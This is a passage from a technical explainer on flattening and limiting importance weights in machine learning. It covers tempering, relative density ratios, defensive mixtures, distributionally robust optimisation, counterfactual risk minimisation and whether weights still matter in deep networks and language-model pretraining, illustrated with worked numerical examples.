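Mixing also does not cure infinite variance, since multiplying it by λ² leaves it infinite. When the variance is finite, mixing can still move the mean further from the real target's than tempering does at the same ESS. In the normal example with a shift of 2, an ESS fraction of one half requires λ = 0.137, so 86% of the mixed target is the source and its mean is 0.27, compared with 0.83 for tempering. But the mixed target keeps more of the far tail, with 0.31% of its probability above 4, compared with 0.08% for the tempered target and 2.3% for the real one.

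### The relative density ratio

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, flatten the weights by changing the denominator of the density ratio:

r_b = p / (b p + (1 − b) q) = w / (b w + 1 − b)

At b = 0 this is the ordinary weight, and at b = 1 every weight is 1. For any b above 0, r_b never exceeds 1/b, however large w becomes. Small weights are all scaled by about the same factor, 1/(1 − b), so the relative ratio acts as a smooth cap. It helps to check which convention a paper uses, because Yamada and colleagues swap b and 1 − b when they turn to training under covariate shift.

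With b = 1/2, the running example's weights, first scaled to average 1, change from 5.5 and 0.5 to 1.69 and 0.67. The portable scan's share falls to 22% and the ESS rises to 8.6. Multiplying the original weights by a constant changes the normalised weights under the relative ratio, but not under tempering. Someone who knows the weights only up to a constant must therefore first divide them by their average, which a single enormous weight can distort.

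The three methods belong to one family. Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, write it as

w′ = [ 1 − λ + λ w^s ]^(1/s)

Setting s = 1 mixes the weights with uniform weights, letting s approach 0 tempers them with exponent λ, and setting s = −1 gives the relative ratio with b = 1 − λ. Up to a constant, the corresponding targets are the weighted arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of p and q. The table shows each method at half strength, assuming the original weights average 1.

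| Original weight | Mixing, λ = 1/2 | Tempering, a = 1/2 | Relative ratio, b = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |

All three methods shrink the ratio between the weights of 100 and 0.01 from 10,000 to 100. Mixing does this almost entirely by raising the small weight, and the relative ratio by lowering the large one. Tempering lowers the large weight and raises the small one by the same factor.

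*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) applies a similar formula in the reinforcement learning of language models. It replaces a policy ratio x on expert responses with x/(x + γ), which is the relative ratio multiplied by b, with γ = (1 − b)/b. Its informal analysis assumes that x is exponentially distributed with mean 1 and concludes that the variance falls. Part of that fall comes from making all the weights smaller, which does not spread them more evenly. At γ = 1, the variance drops from 1 to about 0.05, but the ESS fraction rises only from 50% to 77%.

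### Flattening on real data

When the weights are unknown, the relative ratio r_b has a practical advantage over tempered weights because it can be estimated directly. Tempering starts from an estimate of p/q, which is hardest to estimate where it is largest. Yamada and colleagues estimate r_b by fitting a smooth function to it with least squares, and their error bounds are smaller than for the ordinary ratio because r_b has a maximum. However, when they tested whether two samples came from different distributions, setting b as high as 0.95 sometimes made the ratio so flat that real differences were hard to detect.

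They tested both methods on recognising activities from an iPod touch's motion sensor. The training data came from 20 existing users, and the target was a new user with no labelled data. For telling walking from cycling, the average accuracy over 100 runs was 88.0% without weights and 85.4% with full weights. Tempering with exponent one half gave 86.7%, which was still worse than no weights, while the relative ratio at half strength gave 89.2%. For telling walking from running, all three kinds of weights gave between 88% and 89%, compared with 80.3% without weights.

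This comparison changes both the shape of the weights and how they are estimated. Kimura and Hino split each dataset artificially, so they know the density ratio and their experiments isolate the effect of shape. On five classification datasets, the best exponent and the best relative ratio, both chosen on the test data, gave errors within 0.3 percentage points of each other. The shape therefore seems to matter little when the ratio is known, and much of the relative ratio's lead on the iPod data probably came from easier estimation.

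In the same experiments, some flattening helped even when the weights were exact. On the breast-cancer data, full weights gave an error of 41.2%, compared with 38.3% without weights, and tempering reduced it to 36.4%. Searching the whole family for both λ and s gave 31.7%, although the errors varied by more than eight points between trials.

Smooth flattening is also used to learn a decision rule from records of another rule's decisions. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compares its own smooth correction, α-IPS, with two earlier ones. Rules trained with α-IPS earned more reward, especially when the recorded decisions were poor. The earlier corrections were at some disadvantage because they were designed mainly for evaluating a rule, not training one.

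### Defensive mixtures

All the methods so far accept the data as they are and change the weights afterwards. If the analyst controls how the data arise, it is possible to limit the weights in advance. A defensive mixture draws a fraction b of the examples from the target and the rest from the source. The correct importance weight is then

p / (b p + (1 − b) q)

which is the relative density ratio again, with the same maximum of 1/b. This time it introduces no bias, because the denominator is the distribution that really produced the data. If the hospital collected half of its training scans from its current mix and took the other half from the archive, 32.5% would be portable. Their weight would be 1.69, and that of the fixed scans 0.67. The weighted data would represent the hospital's true 55% with an ESS fraction of 81%. The cost is the effort of collecting new scans.

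The method is cheap when the target is the training set itself and the program only chooses how often to draw each example. Mixing in some uniform draws then puts a floor under every example's probability. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, use such a floor to train on data with wrong labels. They first train three small networks briefly and rank all the examples by loss under each. A mislabelled example tends to rank as hard for all three, while a correctly labelled example near the boundary between classes ranks differently from one network to the next. The sampler therefore favours examples whose rank varies. If s_i is the variance of example i's rank, s̄ the average of these variances and N the number of examples, the probability of drawing example i is

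q_i = (s_i + ξ s̄) / ((1 + ξ) N s̄)

and its weight is 1/(N q_i). Without the ξ term, an example with no rank variance would never appear. With it, every example has at least ξ/(1 + ξ) of its uniform probability, so no weight can exceed 1 + 1/ξ. Horváth and colleagues set ξ = 0.1 before training, which limits the weights to 11.

Horváth and colleagues tested the sampler on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after giving wrong labels to the 25% of images with the largest gradients. Test accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 74.9% for uniform sampling. Sampling in proportion to gradient length, which reduces variance when the labels are correct, did no better than guessing. The weights leave the average update unchanged, so the gain must come from the order and spacing of the examples. They suggest that when a wrongly labelled image is sampled rarely but weighted heavily, the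 effect of each update fades before the network memorises the label.

A higher floor makes the weights more even but also removes much of the benefit. With ξ = 1, no weight can exceed 2, but the sampler draws the mislabelled images more often and accuracy falls to 76.1%. The lower floor, however, made updates larger early in training, when their average squared length was about 2.8 times that of uniform sampling. In two other test settings with a high learning rate, one run in three collapsed during the first pass through the data. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first five passes prevented this.

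## How can a limit on concentration be built into the training objective?

Caps and flattening adjust existing weights. Other methods choose the weights by optimisation during training, and these weights concentrate by default. The weighted loss Σ v_i ℓ_i is linear in the normalised weights v_i, so maximising it over the weights puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss, and minimising it puts all the weight on the example with the lowest. In both cases, the effective sample size (ESS) is 1 unless several examples tie.

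The best-studied case is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model against the worst reweighting of the data within a set limit:

minimise over θ the maximum over allowed v of Σ v_i ℓ(z_i; θ)

This helps when the target distribution is unknown. If the hospital does not know what share of next year's scans will be portable, it can train a model that performs acceptably for every share in some range. At each update, the program computes the losses, finds the allowed weights that give the largest weighted loss, and updates the parameters using the weighted gradient Σ v_i ∇ℓ_i.

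The worst weighted loss depends on which weights the method allows. Suppose five examples have losses of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6, which average 2. With no limit on the weights, the worst weighted loss is 6, because all the weight can go to the last example. That training step then uses only that example.

### Penalising uneven weights

One approach is to subtract a penalty for moving away from equal weights. With the KL divergence from equal weights as the penalty, and t as its strength, the weights maximise

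Σ v_i ℓ_i − t Σ v_i log(n v_i)

The second sum equals log n minus the entropy of the weights, so this is also known as an entropy penalty or entropy bonus. To find the maximum, add a multiplier μ for the condition that the weights sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to v_i to zero:

ℓ_i − t (log(n v_i) + 1) − μ = 0

Everything here except ℓ_i and v_i is the same for all examples, so log v_i is ℓ_i/t plus a constant, and

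v_i = exp(ℓ_i/t) / Σ exp(ℓ_j/t)

For the five examples, this gives:

| Penalty strength t | ESS | Share of the example with loss 6 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 97% | 5.85 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 56% | 3.89 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 29% | 2.49 |

The running example's weights could arise in this way. If one scan's loss exceeds each of the other nine losses by log 11, or about 2.4, then at t = 1 it gets 11 times the weight of each other scan. Doubling t reduces the ratio to √11, as tempering with an exponent of one half does. These weights are exp(ℓ_i) raised to the power 1/t, so the ESS never falls as t rises. The bisection method for tempering therefore also finds the t that gives a chosen ESS.

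The ESS depends on the scale of the losses as well as on t, so fixing t does not guarantee a particular ESS. Among a thousand examples, one whose loss exceeds the rest by 7t takes 52% of the weight. If the losses span a range of at most B, no weight can be more than R = exp(B/t) times another, and the ESS fraction is at least 4R/(1 + R)². This lower bound is 79% at t = B and 42% at t = B/2. As the losses become more alike during training, the weights become more even without any change in t.

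### Limits that guarantee an ESS

A limit on the chi-square divergence from equal weights is a limit on the ESS, because that divergence equals n/ESS − 1:

χ²(v‖u) ≤ r is the same condition as ESS ≥ n/(1 + r)

For example, with 10 examples, setting r = 0.25 guarantees an ESS of at least 8. A penalty on the squared norm Σ v_i² is also a chi-square penalty, since the two differ only by constants.

Papers define the divergence differently. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) multiplies it by one half, so its limit ρ corresponds to r = 2ρ and guarantees an ESS of n/(1 + 2ρ). *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) omits this factor. Copying a limit of 1 from the first definition to the second therefore raises the guaranteed ESS from a third of the data to half.

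The worst weights under a chi-square limit are proportional to the amount by which each loss exceeds a threshold η, and examples below the threshold get nothing:

v_i proportional to max(ℓ_i − η, 0)

If the limit is loose enough to matter but tight enough that every example keeps some weight, the worst weighted loss has a simple form. Write ℓ̄ for the average loss and V for the average squared distance of the losses from ℓ̄. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

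Σ v_i ℓ_i − ℓ̄ = Σ (v_i − 1/n)(ℓ_i − ℓ̄) ≤ √(r/n) · √(nV) = √(rV)

and the worst weights reach this bound. The objective is then ℓ̄ + √(rV), which is the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. For the five examples V is 4.4, so a limit of r = 1 gives 2 + √4.4, or about 4.1. Mandal (2026), in *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data*, credits the link between chi-square DRO and variance penalties to Duchi and Namkoong.

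Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level a limits each weight separately:

v_i ≤ 1/(an)

Since Σ v_i² cannot exceed the largest weight times the sum of the weights, it is at most 1/(an), so the ESS is at least an. The worst weights give each example the maximum share, starting from the highest loss, until the weight runs out. When an is a whole number, CVaR is the average loss of the worst an examples.

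CVaR also protects subgroups that nobody has identified. Averaging the loss over a subgroup that makes up a fraction s of the data means giving each member a weight of 1/(sn). CVaR at level a allows those weights whenever s is at least a, so it is never lower than the average loss in any such subgroup. At a = 0.1, it would cover the hospital's portable scans even if the archive did not record the type of machine. At that level, the ESS would be at least 100 with a thousand scans, but with ten scans a single scan could take all the weight.

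The three methods distribute the weight differently even at the same ESS. In the table, each one is set to give the five examples an ESS of 2.

| Loss | KL penalty, t = 2.25 | Chi-square limit, r = 1.5 | CVaR, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 19% | 50% |
| 6 | 69% | 67% | 50% |
| Weighted loss | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The chi-square limit gives the highest weighted loss because it finds the worst weights with an ESS of at least 2. CVaR gives the losses of 2 and 6 the same weight, so it is less sensitive to a single outlier, and this difference grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose that one of 1,000 losses is high and the others are equal. If both methods guarantee an ESS of 100, CVaR gives the outlier at most 1% of the weight, while the chi-square limit can give it almost 10%.

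Under both limits, the weights do not depend on the scale of the losses. If the five losses were a thousand times smaller, the chi-square limit would still put 67% of the weight on the largest, even though the differences between the losses would hardly matter. A penalty would instead leave the weights almost equal.

Some methods weight whole groups instead of examples, and limiting the group weights does not limit how much weight one example can have. In the running example, giving the portable and fixed scans equal total weight makes the two group weights as even as possible, but the one portable scan still gets half the total, and the ESS over the ten scans is 3.6. Cao and colleagues train a single artificial neuron against the worst mixture of K known groups, with an optional KL or chi-square penalty of strength ν on the group weights. They prove that their algorithm comes within a constant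 factor of the best achievable error even when some labels are wrong. The penalty also makes the problem quicker to solve, because the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ε grows roughly as √(1/ν) log(1/ε) instead of √K/ε.

### Small batches underestimate the worst case

Finding the worst-case weights for a whole dataset requires computing every example's loss at every update. Large-scale training usually finds them within a small batch instead, which introduces bias.

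Suppose a model reads every fixed scan correctly, with loss 0, and misreads every portable scan, with loss 1. Portable scans make up a tenth of the archive, so the archive's CVaR at level 0.1 is 1. In a batch of ten, the same level allows one scan to take all the weight, so the batch's CVaR is 1 if it contains any portable scans and 0 otherwise. Since 35% of batches contain none, the average batch CVaR is 0.65. It rises to 0.88 for batches of a hundred and 0.96 for batches of a thousand.

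The error always goes in this direction. CVaR can also be written as a minimum over a threshold η:

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/(an)) Σ max(ℓ_i − η, 0) }

Batch training picks the best η separately for each batch, and the average of those separate minima cannot exceed the minimum for the whole dataset. Levy and colleagues prove limits on the resulting bias, and on the variance of the batch gradient, for losses between 0 and B and gradients no longer than G. Up to constant factors, for a batch of n:

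| Objective | Bias | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level a | B/√(an) | G²/(an) |
| Chi-square limit ρ | B √((1 + ρ) log n / n) | No general bound that shrinks with n |
| Chi-square penalty of strength λ | B²/(λn) | G² (1 + B/λ)/n |

For CVaR, both bounds depend on αn, the ESS that the limit guarantees within a batch. The chi-square limit also guarantees an ESS, but the weights vary from batch to batch. Levy and colleagues show that for any batch size there are problems in which the gradient's variance is at least proportional to ρ. They therefore recommend solving the penalised problem and adjusting λ during training until the weights satisfy the limit.

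These bias bounds are nearly tight when losses take only two values, as in the hospital example. When the losses are spread out smoothly, the bias shrinks as 1/n for every objective in the table, which may explain why it was small in practice. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a mixture of handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error from batching became negligible at batch sizes as small as 10, and batch training needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient evaluations than methods that use the full dataset at each step. DRO also generalised better than ordinary training on both tasks. They also tried an estimator that removes nearly all the bias by occasionally drawing much larger batches, but its extra variance made it perform worse than plain batches. Their proofs assume convex losses, so they don't cover most neural networks.

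Another way to avoid the bias for CVaR is to train η as an extra parameter along with the model. The objective is then an ordinary average, so batches of any size give unbiased gradients. However, the upper bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/a² instead of 1/a.

The full training set is itself a sample, so the same bias appears even without batches. Mandal notes that the worst-case value computed from n examples has a bias of order 1/√n, and corrects it by splitting the sample, using the threshold form of the objective. Mandal applies this to choosing whom to treat based on past records. If few people have treatment effects close to zero, the correction lets the loss from an imperfect rule shrink faster than 1/√n, and at best almost as fast as 1/n. In a partly simulated test based on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, the robust rules did better than standard ones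 when the training and test counties differed, and were competitive when they did not.

### Penalties on learned weights

DRO raises the weights of high-loss examples. Methods that learn which examples to keep often lower those weights instead, but they need a limit for the same reason.

*Unaligned Image-to-Image Translation by Learning to Reweight* (Xie, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trains networks to turn images of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras, when both collections contain irrelevant pictures. A second network assigns each image a weight β_i, and the weights in a batch of n always add up to n. Training lowers the weighted translation loss, so weight moves towards images that are easy to translate, and the weights of irrelevant images, which are harder, fall towards zero. But nothing stops the weights of useful images from falling too, until only the easiest images have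 much weight left.

To prevent this, Xie and colleagues add an "effective sample size loss", the length of the weight vector:

‖β‖ = √(Σ β_i²) = n/√ESS

For a batch of 20, this runs from 4.5 with equal weights to 20 when one image has all the weight. In tests on cat pictures mixed with horses, the network selected only a few images when the penalty's strength was zero or very low. As the strength rose, more cats gained weight while the horses stayed near zero. At a strength of 10, all the weights were close to 1, and the network no longer distinguished cats from horses. The penalty is therefore useful only at intermediate strengths, because it favours equal weights for all images, including irrelevant ones.

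With the penalty strength set to 1, the weights separated relevant from irrelevant images with 79% to 100% accuracy across seven collections. In seven of eight translation tasks, the generated images matched real ones more closely than images from the same system with equal weights. These quality scores all use the same penalty strength, so they show the benefit of the weighting as a whole but not of the penalty alone. The method also discarded some useful images. The horse collection contained few close-ups of heads, so zebra heads were hard to translate and received low weights.

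Loss is a poor guide when labels are wrong, because a mislabelled example also tends to have a high loss. DRO then gives weight to the errors, and limiting the ESS only spreads that weight over more of them. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, replace the loss with a different score. Optimal transport measures the cheapest way of moving one distribution onto another. Their score f_i is the rate at which the cost of moving the training data onto a small, trusted reference set rises as example i gains weight. The weights minimise

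Σ f_i v_i + τ KL(v‖u)

and the derivation above, with the sign of the score reversed, gives v_i proportional to exp(−f_i/τ). Without the KL term, all the weight would go to the examples with the lowest score.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds placed on land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The reference set consisted of the two rare combinations of bird and background. Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations was 62.6% with ordinary training and 90.9% with the method.

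The average weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land. The four group averages imply an ESS of at most about 1,340, or 28% of the training set. The actual ESS is lower because the weights also varied a good deal within each group.

When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels at random, their method's worst-group accuracy fell only to 85.3%. Worst-group accuracy under Group DRO, which raises the weight of whichever group has the highest loss, fell from 90.6% to 52.2%. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, their method reached 71.0% with the original labels, below the 72.9% reached by the best method with the same information.

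Jo and colleagues cap the largest weight in addition to using the KL term, and choose both the cap and τ by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their further comparisons change the reference set, the image features and the score, so the results do not show how much the KL term contributes by itself.

Cha, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FOSSIL*, build the limit into a formula for the weights instead of adding a penalty. The method is for small datasets in which one class is rare. With K classes, the weight of an example is

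w_i = 1/(K p(y_i)) · exp(−d_i/T) · (1 − γ if the example is artificial) · (a factor that rises to 1 early in training)

Here p(y_i) is the frequency of the example's class, d_i is a difficulty score between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature. "Artificial" examples are altered copies of real ones. The last three factors never exceed 1, so no weight exceeds 1/(K p(y_i)). Cha and colleagues show that the gap between training and validation loss shrinks as 1/√ESS, and argue that the maximum weight keeps the ESS proportional to n.

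That argument assumes roughly equal classes, but the method is meant for imbalanced ones. With two classes in a ratio of 9 to 1, the class factor alone reduces the ESS fraction to 36%, and at 19 to 1 it falls to 19%. Capping each weight also does not limit an example's share of the total, because the other weights can shrink. In the tuned version, T falls as low as 0.005, where an example that the model predicts with 90% confidence gets less than a hundred-millionth of the weight of one in the same class that it predicts with certainty. Hard examples lose weight as T falls, because exp(−d/T) gets smaller, although the paper states that they gain weight.

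The experiments gave mixed results. On simulated data with a 9-to-1 class ratio, the method's accuracy averaged over the two classes was 0.83, compared with 0.81 for ordinary training and 0.77 for fixed class weights. On skin images taken with mobile devices, the method detected 60% of the cases in the rare class, twice as many as ordinary training. Training with fixed class weights detected 59%, so most of the improvement on real images probably came from the class factor.

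### When the model determines its own weights

The weights in learning from logged decisions depend directly on the model's parameters. Consider a website that recommends articles and keeps a record of each visitor x_i, the article y_i that it showed, the probability p_i with which it chose that article, and the outcome. To estimate how well a new recommendation rule h would have done, one can weight the outcomes by the new rule's probability of the same choice:

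estimated loss = (1/n) Σ δ_i · h(y_i | x_i) / p_i

where δ_i is the loss on record i. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, train h by minimising an estimate of this kind. Every change to h changes the weights. When the weights are fixed, a large one makes the result noisy, but the noise is equally likely to help or hurt any given model. When the model sets the weights, training can find rules whose weights happen to fall on lucky records.

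Suppose the site has ten articles, shows one at random to each of 1,000 visitors, and gets 50 clicks. A flexible enough rule can recommend the article they clicked to each of those 50 people, and any article except the one they saw to everyone else. The 50 clicks then have a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 each and the other records have a weight of 0, so the estimated click rate is 50%. On new visitors, the rule may do no better than the original 5%.

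*Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) mentions normalised weights as a remedy for a problem of this type, propensity overfitting. Normalising removes any advantage from raising or lowering all the weights together, but it does not stop the rule from picking out the clicks. In this example, normalising would raise the estimated click rate to 100%. The average weight before normalising is a better warning, since it is 0.5 when it should be close to 1.

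The range of the losses also matters. If a click counts as 0 and no click as 1, a rule that never makes the recorded choices has an estimated loss and variance of zero, and zero is the best possible loss. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore shift the losses to run from −1 for the best outcome to 0 for the worst. A rule can then improve its score only by giving probability to choices that turned out well.

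Even with this change, the estimate is much more reliable for some rules than for others. Suppose the site has just two articles and shows article A with a probability of 99% and article B with a probability of 1%. A was shown to 990 visitors and got 50 clicks, while B was shown to 10 and got one. The estimated click rate is 5.05% for always showing A and 10% for always showing B. But the estimate for B relies on only ten records, each with a weight of 100, and only one of them has a click.

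Swaminathan and Joachims add a penalty for this uncertainty. They cap each weight at M, write u_i for the loss times the capped weight, and minimise

average of u_i + λ √( Var(u) / n )

where Var(u) is the sample variance of the u_i. With λ = 1 and no effective cap, the objective is −0.05 + 0.007, or about −0.04, for article A and −0.10 + 0.10 = 0 for article B. Training now prefers A. In general, the penalty favours rules similar to the one that produced the records, because their weights stay close to 1.

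The penalty comes from a bound on the true loss of every rule under consideration. With high probability,

true loss ≤ average of u_i + √( 18 Q Var(u) / n ) + 15 M Q / (n − 1)

where Q grows with the flexibility of the set of rules. If the variance is small enough, the error shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, as *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) points out.

This variance penalty is also a kind of DRO. It has the form √(rV) with r = λ²/n, so it protects against the worst reweighting of the records that keeps the ESS at or above n/(1 + λ²/n). For a thousand records and λ = 1, that minimum is 999. Even within that limit, the worst reweighting for article B deletes the one click, and the estimated click rate falls to practically zero.

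The penalty does not prevent overfitting in the ten-article example. The overfitted rule's values of u_i are ten times those of the original random rule, so its estimate and its penalty are both ten times as large. As long as the objective is negative, the overfitted rule has the better score. Once λ exceeds about 7.25, the objective is positive for both rules, and a rule that avoids all the recorded choices scores better than both, at zero. Swaminathan and Joachims warn of this outcome and advise keeping λ low enough that the original rule's objective stays negative. The cap helps more, because M = 2 limits the overfitted rule's estimated click rate to 10%.

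A variance penalty is also awkward to use with small batches, because the square root of the variance is not a sum over records. Swaminathan and Joachims replace the square root with a linear approximation that is a sum over records, and update it repeatedly. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that computing the penalty requires a pass over all the data, which scales badly, and describes an alternative by Wu and Wang that estimates the risk from random samples.

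Another option is to penalise the weights without looking at the outcomes. When losses lie between −1 and 1, the variance of the estimate is at most (1 + χ²)/n, which suggests a penalty of

λ √( (1 + χ²) / n )

or roughly λ/√ESS. The logarithm of 1 + χ² is the Rényi divergence of order 2, so this is a Rényi-divergence penalty. If the site knows its original rule h_0 in full, it can calculate the divergence exactly, including the choices that never appear in the records:

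1 + χ² = average over visitors x of Σ h(y | x)² / h_0(y | x), summed over the articles y

With ten equally likely articles, 1 + χ² is 1 for the original rule and 10 for any rule that always recommends a single article to each visitor. A strong variance penalty favours rules that avoid the recorded choices, but avoiding them does not reduce the χ² penalty. As λ grows, the best rule approaches the original one, where χ² is zero. However, the penalty is just as large for articles with predictable outcomes as for those with widely varying outcomes. KL terms in reinforcement learning similarly keep a language model close to an earlier version.

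## Does concentration still matter in large neural networks?

Weights matter most when a model cannot fit every training example. A straight line fitted to curved data must miss some points, and the weights help determine which ones. A large neural network may be able to fit every example perfectly. Every loss is then zero, so the weighted loss Σ w_i ℓ_i is zero for any positive weights, and the choice of weights does not affect the fit to the training data.

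### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still affect large neural networks. In their main experiment, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They measured the effect by counting how many test images each network labelled as dogs.

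Early in training, the weights clearly changed that count, but the effect faded, and by the end most weightings gave results indistinguishable from equal weights. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings also gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine networks, which removes some of the randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

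The effect also faded when they flipped 5% of the labels, used a different optimiser, or fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but under the more extreme weights its answers took more than 100 epochs to settle. Removing some images of one class did have a lasting effect, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo it.

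Weights kept some of their effect in two cases. The first was training with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, though not with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The second was a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. The effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalisation. They offered an explanation for the first case but not the second.

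These weights differed greatly between classes but were not concentrated on a few examples. Even at 256 to 1, the 5,000 heavier images share almost all the weight equally, so the effective sample size (ESS) is about 5,040 out of 10,000. The experiments show that a network can end up not reflecting the target distribution that the importance weights imply, but they did not test what happens when a single example dominates a batch.

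### Why the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton based their hypothesis on work by Soudry and colleagues on linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss has no minimum, because scaling up the parameters of a separating classifier always lowers it. The parameters therefore keep growing during training, and the boundary moves towards the maximum-margin solution, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. That solution depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

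A short calculation shows why. Let m be an example's margin, the classifier's score in favour of the correct class. Once m is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to exp(−m), and

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 11 has the same effect on the loss as reducing the margin by log 11, or about 2.4. That change is large when margins are around 2 but small when they are around 100.

Suppose there is one positive example at x = 1 with weight 11 and one negative example at x = −1 with weight 1, and the score is θx + b. With the loss exp(−m), where m is the margin, the best b for any slope θ is ½ log 11, or about 1.2. This puts the boundary at −1.2/θ, compared with 0 under equal weights. The last column shows the boundary for the loss 1/m, which falls much more slowly as m grows.

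| Slope θ | Boundary with loss exp(−m) | Boundary with loss 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.54 |
| 10 | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| 100 | −0.012 | −0.54 |

With the exponential loss, the effect of the weights disappears as the slope grows. But the slope grows only as the logarithm of the number of training steps, so raising the slope from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps. Most training runs stop long before the weights lose all their influence.

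L2 regularisation preserves the weights' effect because it stops the slope from growing. In this example, adding a penalty of 0.0005θ² to the total loss stops the slope at about 6.9, with the boundary at −0.17. A penalty a hundred times stronger stops it at 3.1, with the boundary at −0.39. The weights are the same in both cases, so their effect depends on a setting that people usually choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton raise this as a practical objection, since nobody knows how much regularisation would give the weights their intended effect.

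The last column of the table shows that the result also depends on the loss function. With a loss that falls as a power of the margin, the boundary stays at −0.54 however large the slope becomes. Importance weights can therefore have a lasting effect even on a classifier that fits all its training data.

Suppose a linear regression model has more parameters than examples and is trained with squared error. Each gradient step on example i moves the parameters along its input x_i, and the example's weight affects only the size of the step. The parameters therefore always equal their starting values plus some linear combination of the inputs, and exactly one such point fits every example. If training reaches zero loss, it ends at that point for any positive weights, even if they change during training, as they do in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). In this setting, DRO ends with the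 same model as ordinary training.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) extends the margin results to the many nonlinear networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. However, a nonlinear network can have several solutions of this kind, and the importance weights might still influence which one training reaches.

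### Noise on the way to the solution

Even if the weights do not change the final solution, concentrated weights can make training noisier and slower. Independent gradient noise behaves like the measurement errors in Kish's design effect, so the gradient from the running example's batch of ten scans is as noisy as one from an equally weighted batch of 3.1. If the network eventually fits every example, this noise disappears because all the gradients shrink to zero, but until then each update depends heavily on a single scan.

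A heavy weight also limits the learning rate. Suppose a linear model with squared-error loss trains on one scan at a time, and each input has length 1. An update with learning rate η multiplies the error on that scan by 1 − ηw. With the hospital's importance weights, a portable scan has w = 5.5, so its error grows with each update unless η is below 0.36. At η = 0.18, one update removes 99% of the error on a portable scan but only 9% of the error on a fixed scan, which has w = 0.5. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that networks trained with more extreme importance weights took longer to settle.

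A weight thus acts much like a separate learning rate for its example. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* describes its method, ADAPT, as giving samples different learning rates according to a similarity-based measure of quality, while keeping every sample in training.

### Why language models are different

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, usually does not fit every example. Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining* that the datasets are so large that the model typically trains on each sample only once. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 175 billion tokens. With one pass through the data, the model cannot train on a sample repeatedly until its loss reaches zero.

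Text is also ambiguous. Suppose the same context appears ten times, followed nine times by one word and once by another. No model can predict both words with certainty, so the loss cannot reach zero however large the model is. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the model gives the rarer word a probability of 10%. If the rarer word's occurrence has a weight of 11 and the others have a weight of 1, the probability that minimizes the loss rises to 55%, and further training does not reverse the change.

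The noise does not disappear either, because the next word is still uncertain and individual gradients remain large even at the best solution. Larger batches or a lower learning rate can average out this noise, but a low ESS makes both less effective. Fine-tuning lies in between. It may repeat a small dataset several times, but usually stops well before the effect of the weights would fade.

### Weights that depend on the loss

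Most experiments with example weights in modern networks favour examples with high losses. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, used the exponential weights that come from KL-divergence DRO, but stopped counting the loss above a fixed level τ:

w_i = exp( min(ℓ_i, τ) / (τ + 1) )

Since cross-entropy losses are never negative, every weight lies between 1 and exp(τ/(τ + 1)), which is always below 2.72. With τ = 1, the maximum is 1.65 and the ESS is at least 94% of the batch. The method therefore changes the weights only slightly.

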